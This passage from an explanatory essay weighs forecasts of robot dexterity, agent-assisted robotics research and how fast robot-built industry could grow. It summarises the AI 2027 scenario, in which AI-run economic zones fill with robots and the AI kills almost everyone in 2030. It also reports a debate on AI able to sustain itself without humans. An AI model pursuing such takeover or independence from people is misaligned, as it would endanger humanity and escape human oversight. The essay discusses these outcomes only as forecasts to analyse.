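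A strict judge could still decline to count the milestone as met, because the robots ran in a separate lane and none raced the world's fastest runners over 5 km. The organisers said that about 40% of the robots in 2026 navigated autonomously, including Honor's winner, while people steered the rest remotely. On any reasonable reading, the forecasters were about two years too pessimistic about running speed.

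The difference between running and folding probably arises because running is easier to learn in a simulator, where a robot can fall millions of times without damage. Ken Goldberg's point about simulators explains why this training works less well for hands. A runner mostly has to deal with its own body and the ground, while a robot that folds laundry has to deal with cloth that changes shape every time the robot touches it. Because running is the easier problem, the race doesn't show that household robots are also ahead of schedule.

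### A robotics worker's forecasts

*My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023) shows a similar gap between software and robots in one person's forecasts. Its author had worked at startups in field robotics (machines for places such as farms and building sites) and wrote the list in October 2023 to decide what to work on next. The author gave each guess a probability of about 40% to 70% and has graded the results every year.

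The early predictions about robots were mostly negative, and most of them were right. The author expected no commercial robots controlled by language models in 2023, and expected that robots would still work too poorly for production in 2024. For 2025, the author predicted delivery robots driven by language models, and demonstrations of household and factory robots that multimodal models could control with almost no adaptation. The demonstrations happened, but the author knew of no delivery robots that used language models and marked that prediction as leaning false. The review concluded that the forecasts had been well calibrated on software "but too bullish on robotics".

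The list predicted that in 2026 general-purpose robots would begin to be useful for some tasks in homes, warehouses and factories, such as cleaning and sorting. They would be expensive, rare and "not particularly reliable", but Tesla and others would be making them at scale. This describes late 2026 fairly well, with some exceptions. Figure streamed eight hours of continuous parcel sorting in May, and its results in homes are not reliable. Production at scale is more doubtful for Tesla, whose output is unknown, than for the Chinese makers. A generous grader could count the prediction as about half right, which is what its author's stated probabilities implied.

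### Brooks's ten-year prediction

In January 2026, Rodney Brooks added a ten-year prediction about humanoid robots to his annual review. He expects the dexterity of deployable robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to remain unsafe to be near unless engineers develop new kinds of mechanical systems. He will review the prediction every year until 1 January 2037. In 2018 he thought dexterous robot hands might be generally available as early as 2030 and hoped for them by 2040, so he has become more pessimistic about how soon they could arrive.

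Filmed demonstrations do not persuade Brooks, who calls them "humanoid theater". He complains that the homes in them are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. He gives an early example from 2019, a film in which a humanoid carries a parcel from a van to a front step. He thinks robots are not much closer to doing this on a real street now than they were then.

Brooks's prediction about hands has no clear test, because people can disagree about what counts as "pathetic". A fair test would use a robot anyone can buy and tasks that depend on fingers, such as threading a needle, fastening small buttons and finding a key in a full pocket. If the robot succeeded nine times in ten and took no more than twice as long as a person, Brooks would be wrong. His forecast about safety is harder to refute, because if a company sold a safe walking robot in 2032, he could reply that it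 used a new kind of mechanical system. To prevent that, he would have to say now which changes to motors or joints would count as new.

The Miami video shows the danger he has in mind. Optimus weighs about 160 pounds (73 kg) and could have badly hurt any child standing behind it when it fell. A safety body could settle this part of the prediction by certifying a walking robot to work beside people without a barrier.

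Musk's forecast of household chores will provide an earlier test. He expects Optimus to take out the rubbish, wash dishes and put them in the cupboard by May 2028. Wet plates are slippery, heavy and breakable, so a robot that washed them reliably in ordinary homes would have far better hands than Brooks expects, more than eight years before his deadline. If Optimus can't do it by then, Musk will have missed another date, but Brooks's forecast can't be confirmed until 2037.

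## Would self-improving AI bring capable robots sooner?

Self-improving AI would probably bring capable robots sooner, mostly by speeding up software development. Coding agents already do some of the research on robot control. They help less with manufacturing robots, testing how long they last and building factories, all of which take time however good the plans are.

People who expect a large effect think automated researchers would work out how to control robots, design better ones, and then direct factories where robots build more robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job would need little further work to control a robot, because it would already have the spatial reasoning and physical prediction that mechanical engineering and animation require. He also thinks hardware is not the bottleneck, since people have used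 remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. Rodney Brooks, by contrast, thinks skilled hands depend on touch.

Teleoperation offers a rough test of this disagreement because a person controls an existing robot. Expert operators in Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding trial succeeded about 81% of the time, so an AI as capable as these operators could make existing robots much more useful for jobs like laundry, though the robots would still be clumsier than a person.

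### AI agents as robotics researchers

Robotics research is slow partly because people have to watch the robot, put the objects back after each attempt and decide what to change. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave most of this work to coding agents. With feedback from people, the agents wrote code that kept the robot within safe limits, reset the scene and judged whether an attempt had succeeded. They wrote the judging code using only a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. The agents then revised the training methods on their own and tested the results on real robots.

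The robots reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. This rate allows for eight retries, so it measures recovery from errors as well as precision and can't be compared with a first-attempt success rate.

Extra robots made the research faster, but not in proportion to their number. With eight robots instead of one, the time to master pushing a T-shaped block into place fell from about five hours to two, and the time to master inserting pins fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. That is roughly 2.5 times the speed with eight times the robots. If that pattern held, a tenfold speedup over one robot would take nearly 200 robots. The robots often stood idle while the agents read logs and wrote code, and token use grew faster than the number of robots.

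Simulation can replace much of this robot time. In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a picture of a robot's workspace, and the agent used it to build a rough simulator. The agent practised on tasks it set itself and saved useful code in a toolbox. It then made five attempts at each task on a real robot, which took about ten minutes in total. After each attempt, it corrected the simulator where necessary, tried several repairs in simulation and chose what to use next.

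The resulting programs succeeded in 26 of 30 trials of stowing plates, folding a towel and scanning barcodes. The best rival method, a version of ENPIRE, succeeded in three. ENPIRE normally relies on many more real attempts, so the result mainly shows how much simulation helps when robot time is scarce. The agent worked without teleoperated recordings, which makes Ken Goldberg's data gap less of an obstacle for tasks like these. But it used only one type of robot, and a person reset the scene between attempts.

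Hu and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that better general AI produces better robots. They compared several AI models on barcode tasks in a second simulator rather than on the real robot. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 67% to 82%, cutting failures by almost half with no change to the hardware.

Another of their tests complicates Binder's claim that an AI able to do remote work could operate a robot. When a coding agent chose the robot's movements one at a time, the robot spent over 50 times longer waiting for the model than moving, and never finished in time. Writing a complete program beforehand worked much better. For now, a capable AI may be more useful for programming a robot in advance than for controlling it move by move.

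Other researchers have used agents in similar ways. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an agent that ran training experiments for a simulated four-legged robot. Much of the agent's work was fixing engineering problems. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) covers systems that write control programs for one-armed, two-armed and humanoid robots, and warns that code refined for one benchmark tends to overfit it.

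These experiments do not show how much faster a whole robotics company would progress with agents. The tasks also have clear outcomes. A program can check whether a pin is in its hole, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether a kitchen is clean enough for its owner. Agents that improve by trial and error need such a check in robotics, as in coding.

### Designing a body and testing it

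*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could design a robot as well as its program. The agents designed small robots on a computer, using plastic building bricks, motors and a 3D-printed part, that had to cross obstacles such as steps, gaps and a rope. People then assembled the successful designs by hand.

None of the first 15 designs that passed in simulation crossed the real course. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears came out of mesh. The simulator used public data about the parts, and some of it was badly wrong. One kind of pin held less than a fifth of the load it could hold in the simulation.

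An agent then requested measurements of the parts and used videos of real runs to correct the simulator. After that, 73% of the designs that passed in simulation at the two easier levels also worked on the real course. When agents watched videos of the remaining failures and redesigned the robots, the share rose to 93%. Agents can therefore learn engineering, but they need physical tests to do it.

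The project involved 16,427 simulations and 135 physical robots. Building, repairing and testing the robots took an estimated 240 hours, or just under two hours each. A humanoid has far more parts, many of them custom-made, so each round of physical testing would take much longer.

| Work | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Control software | Writing code and testing it in simulation | Trials on the real robot |
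| Mechanical design | Comparing thousands of designs | Making parts and assembling prototypes |
| Reliability tests | Planning tests and diagnosing failures | Running enough robots for enough hours |
| Wear tests | Predicting which parts will fail | Running parts until they wear out |
| Factories | Layout, purchasing and management | Construction and installing machinery |

Suppose a company needs a year to design a robot and write its software, and another year to build and test it. If AI did the first year's work ten times as fast, the project would take a little over 13 months instead of 24. Even if that work took no time at all, the project would still take 12 months. AI could also shorten the second year by getting more designs right the first time, as the corrected simulator did for the brick robots.

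Extra robots can shorten some of the physical tests too. The household reliability test that would take one robot three months could take a hundred robots about a day, but it would not show how a three-year-old robot behaves. If a joint must last 20,000 hours, a single continuous test takes more than two years. Engineers can apply heavier loads to wear the joint out sooner, but they then have to assume it would fail the same way in normal use. A company might sell robots with short-lived joints and replace the joints often, which would save time but raise the cost of the robots' work.

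### Robots that build robots

Once capable robots exist, companies must make many of them before robots can do much of the world's physical work. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million is a thousandfold increase, which takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). That would take about ten years if the number doubled every year, or two and a half years if it doubled every three months.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the organisation called a rough research note, considers how fast such growth could become. It predicts that the industrial explosion will begin after the intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to produce millions of robots.

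Forethought divides the process into stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through devices such as phones with cameras and microphones. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold by making workers twice as productive, making firms three times as productive, and moving enough people into manual work to double that workforce. Multiplying these gains may exaggerate the total, since they may overlap if, as is probable, the best firms already employ better workers.

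Robots then replace the human workers, and factories full of robots produce the parts and machines for more such factories. In the final stage, very small machines build things from tiny components and might double their numbers in days or weeks. Forethought bases that limit on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but not that anyone could build machines that reproduce as fast and also make everything a modern economy needs.

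The estimates for robots made with existing technology are easier to examine. Let K be the value of the buildings and equipment needed to produce one dollar of output a year, and let s be the share of output that goes into additional buildings and equipment. If new equipment starts work immediately, then

doubling time = 0.69 × K / s

In Forethought's figures for American manufacturing, K is about 2.1, which Forethought read as a doubling time of about two years. The formula gives 1.4 years if everything goes into expansion, because new equipment helps to make more equipment before the two years are up. Construction delays lengthen this time. Forethought then assumed that superhuman management could make growth two to four times as fast, and arrived at a doubling time of a year or less. Much of that result depends on the management assumption, which nobody has tested.

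For their number to grow, robots must also last longer than they take to build their replacements. If each robot contributes enough work to build one new robot a year, their number doubles in about nine months when robots last ten years on average, and in about 17 months when they last two. If they last only one year, their number never grows, because every new robot replaces a broken one. The durability problems that Tesla reports with Optimus could therefore limit growth as well as raise costs.

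Binder made a more detailed estimate from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry uses. He calculated how fast, at most, all the necessary industries could expand together, so his estimate covers mines and power stations as well as factories. He estimated that with robots in place of workers, output would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

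Such growth would start more slowly because the present economy has the wrong mix of industries for it. In Binder's model, machine tools run short, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and the whole economy takes several years. Raw materials matter less, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. If people refused to burn more fossil fuels, doubling times would be closer to two years. Building less durably could shorten them. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with Binder, discusses why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy.

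Binder's calculation assumes that AI and machines can already do all physical work. It is good evidence that capable robots could multiply quickly, but it does not show when robots will become capable. His estimate for full automation also leaves out the tasks that robots may not manage at first. He replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That would be true only if those workers had the right skills and could get to where they were needed.

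### The schedule in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave the fastest detailed schedule, in the version of their scenario where AI companies keep racing. In it, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and tells human workers what to build through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Such an economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with everyone else. By early 2030 robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and in the middle of the year the AI kills almost everyone.

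They expect fast growth partly because a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory cannot make another car factory, which needs presses, machine tools and a building. Binder's tables include those things and still give a doubling time of about a year, so the tables support the growth rate better than the car comparison does.

The jump during 2028 is harder to defend. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that humanoid production would reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 if growth continued but slowed. A million a month, only a year later, would be 60 times that rate. The fastest growth in their main comparison was in American synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when output rose about 4.7-fold a year. The scenario does not require every robot to be a humanoid, though,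 and the world already makes more than two million wheeled robots a month, mostly vacuum cleaners. Its schedule is much easier to believe for simple machines than for general-purpose ones.

New factories also take time. Tesla's Shanghai car plant began trial production eight months after groundbreaking, but similar projects outside China usually take two years or more. Companies can convert an existing American car plant in six to ten months. Kokotajlo and colleagues rely on conversion, but at present speeds companies could complete only one or two rounds of it in a single year.

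Precision gears for the joints, called reducers, would also run short. Denain and Rivière calculated that the entire world supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Hands as complex as those of Optimus could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

They then assumed that robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. In that case, they thought the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assumed ordinary human management and left out any help from robots in building more robots, so a superintelligence could beat these figures. To keep to the schedule in *AI 2027*, it would have to exceed the upper figure two years earlier.

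The table shows how long ten doublings would take at several growth rates. The rates are for different quantities, so they are not competing forecasts.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robots in the world, most recent doubling (Forethought) | 6 years | 60 years |
| Annual production of humanoids, 2022–2025 (Denain and Rivière) | 6 months | 5 years |
| Production of established robot types after a surge in demand (Denain and Rivière) | 10–16 months | 8–13 years |
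| Output of a fully automated economy (Binder) | About 1 year | About 10 years |
| The same economy without more fossil fuels (Binder) | Closer to 2 years | Closer to 20 years |

Robots may also become cheaper to make as companies gain experience, which would shorten later doublings. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubled after every three, and the first three doublings took a year each, ten doublings would take about five and a half years. But humanoid production has grown quickly partly because it started from almost nothing, so its six-month doubling time may not last.

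### Could AI keep going without people?

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, about a much more demanding milestone, self-sufficient AI. Cotra defines this as AI systems with enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing their population if every human died. She thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

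If self-sufficient AI appears within ten years, an observer should multiply the odds of Cotra's view over Lee's by more than five. If it does not, the observer should divide those odds by at least 1.8.

Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Lee thinks both are inadequate, and he worries most about energy use, reliability and the cost of repairs. He recalls writing six years earlier that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The robots worked well and the company has grown a lot, but they are still far from everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to at least 100 million affordable, repairable machines. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would grow from 100,000 to about 100 million in ten years, the low end of his range, so Lee could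 accept Binder's growth rate and still expect a long wait for the prototype.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experts never write down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because they would lack the knowledge of the thousands of specialists who keep particular machines working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip factories are so valuable, and that AI may become good enough at learning to recover the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories, where companies have a clear reason to pay for the training, than for the many obscure suppliers those factories depend on.

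Supply chains raise a similar difficulty. A mine in Chile may need a person on site for the 1% of the work that its machines can't do, and telephone lines and crawl spaces all over the world may need people too. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough to fill such gaps, while Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these scattered tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. Lee expects companies to prefer cheaper specialised machines assisted by people.

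Lee's version would still allow very fast industrial growth. By Binder's reasoning, an economy that had automated 99% of its work could grow up to a hundredfold before it ran out of people to do the remaining 1%, provided people could do that work wherever it arose. An industrial explosion therefore does not require self-sufficient AI, and robots could transform manufacturing long before Cotra's milestone.

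Cotra and Lee largely agree about what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would like to see measurements of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. But her forecast also allows for superintelligent AI inventing tiny, partly biological machines instead, so slow progress with humanoids would not completely refute it.

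Lee would move his dates earlier if humanoids became cheaper, easier to repair and more capable faster than he expects. He would count a rapid rise in their numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were still poor. Few of the humanoids shipped so far do paid work, so hours of paid work and repair costs per hour worked would be better measures than shipments.

Cotra also wants someone to track how many people the AI supply chain needs. She guesses that it currently needs tens of millions. A fall to one million would be substantial evidence for her view even if no humanoid robot could fold a shirt, because specialised machines could account for most of the fall.
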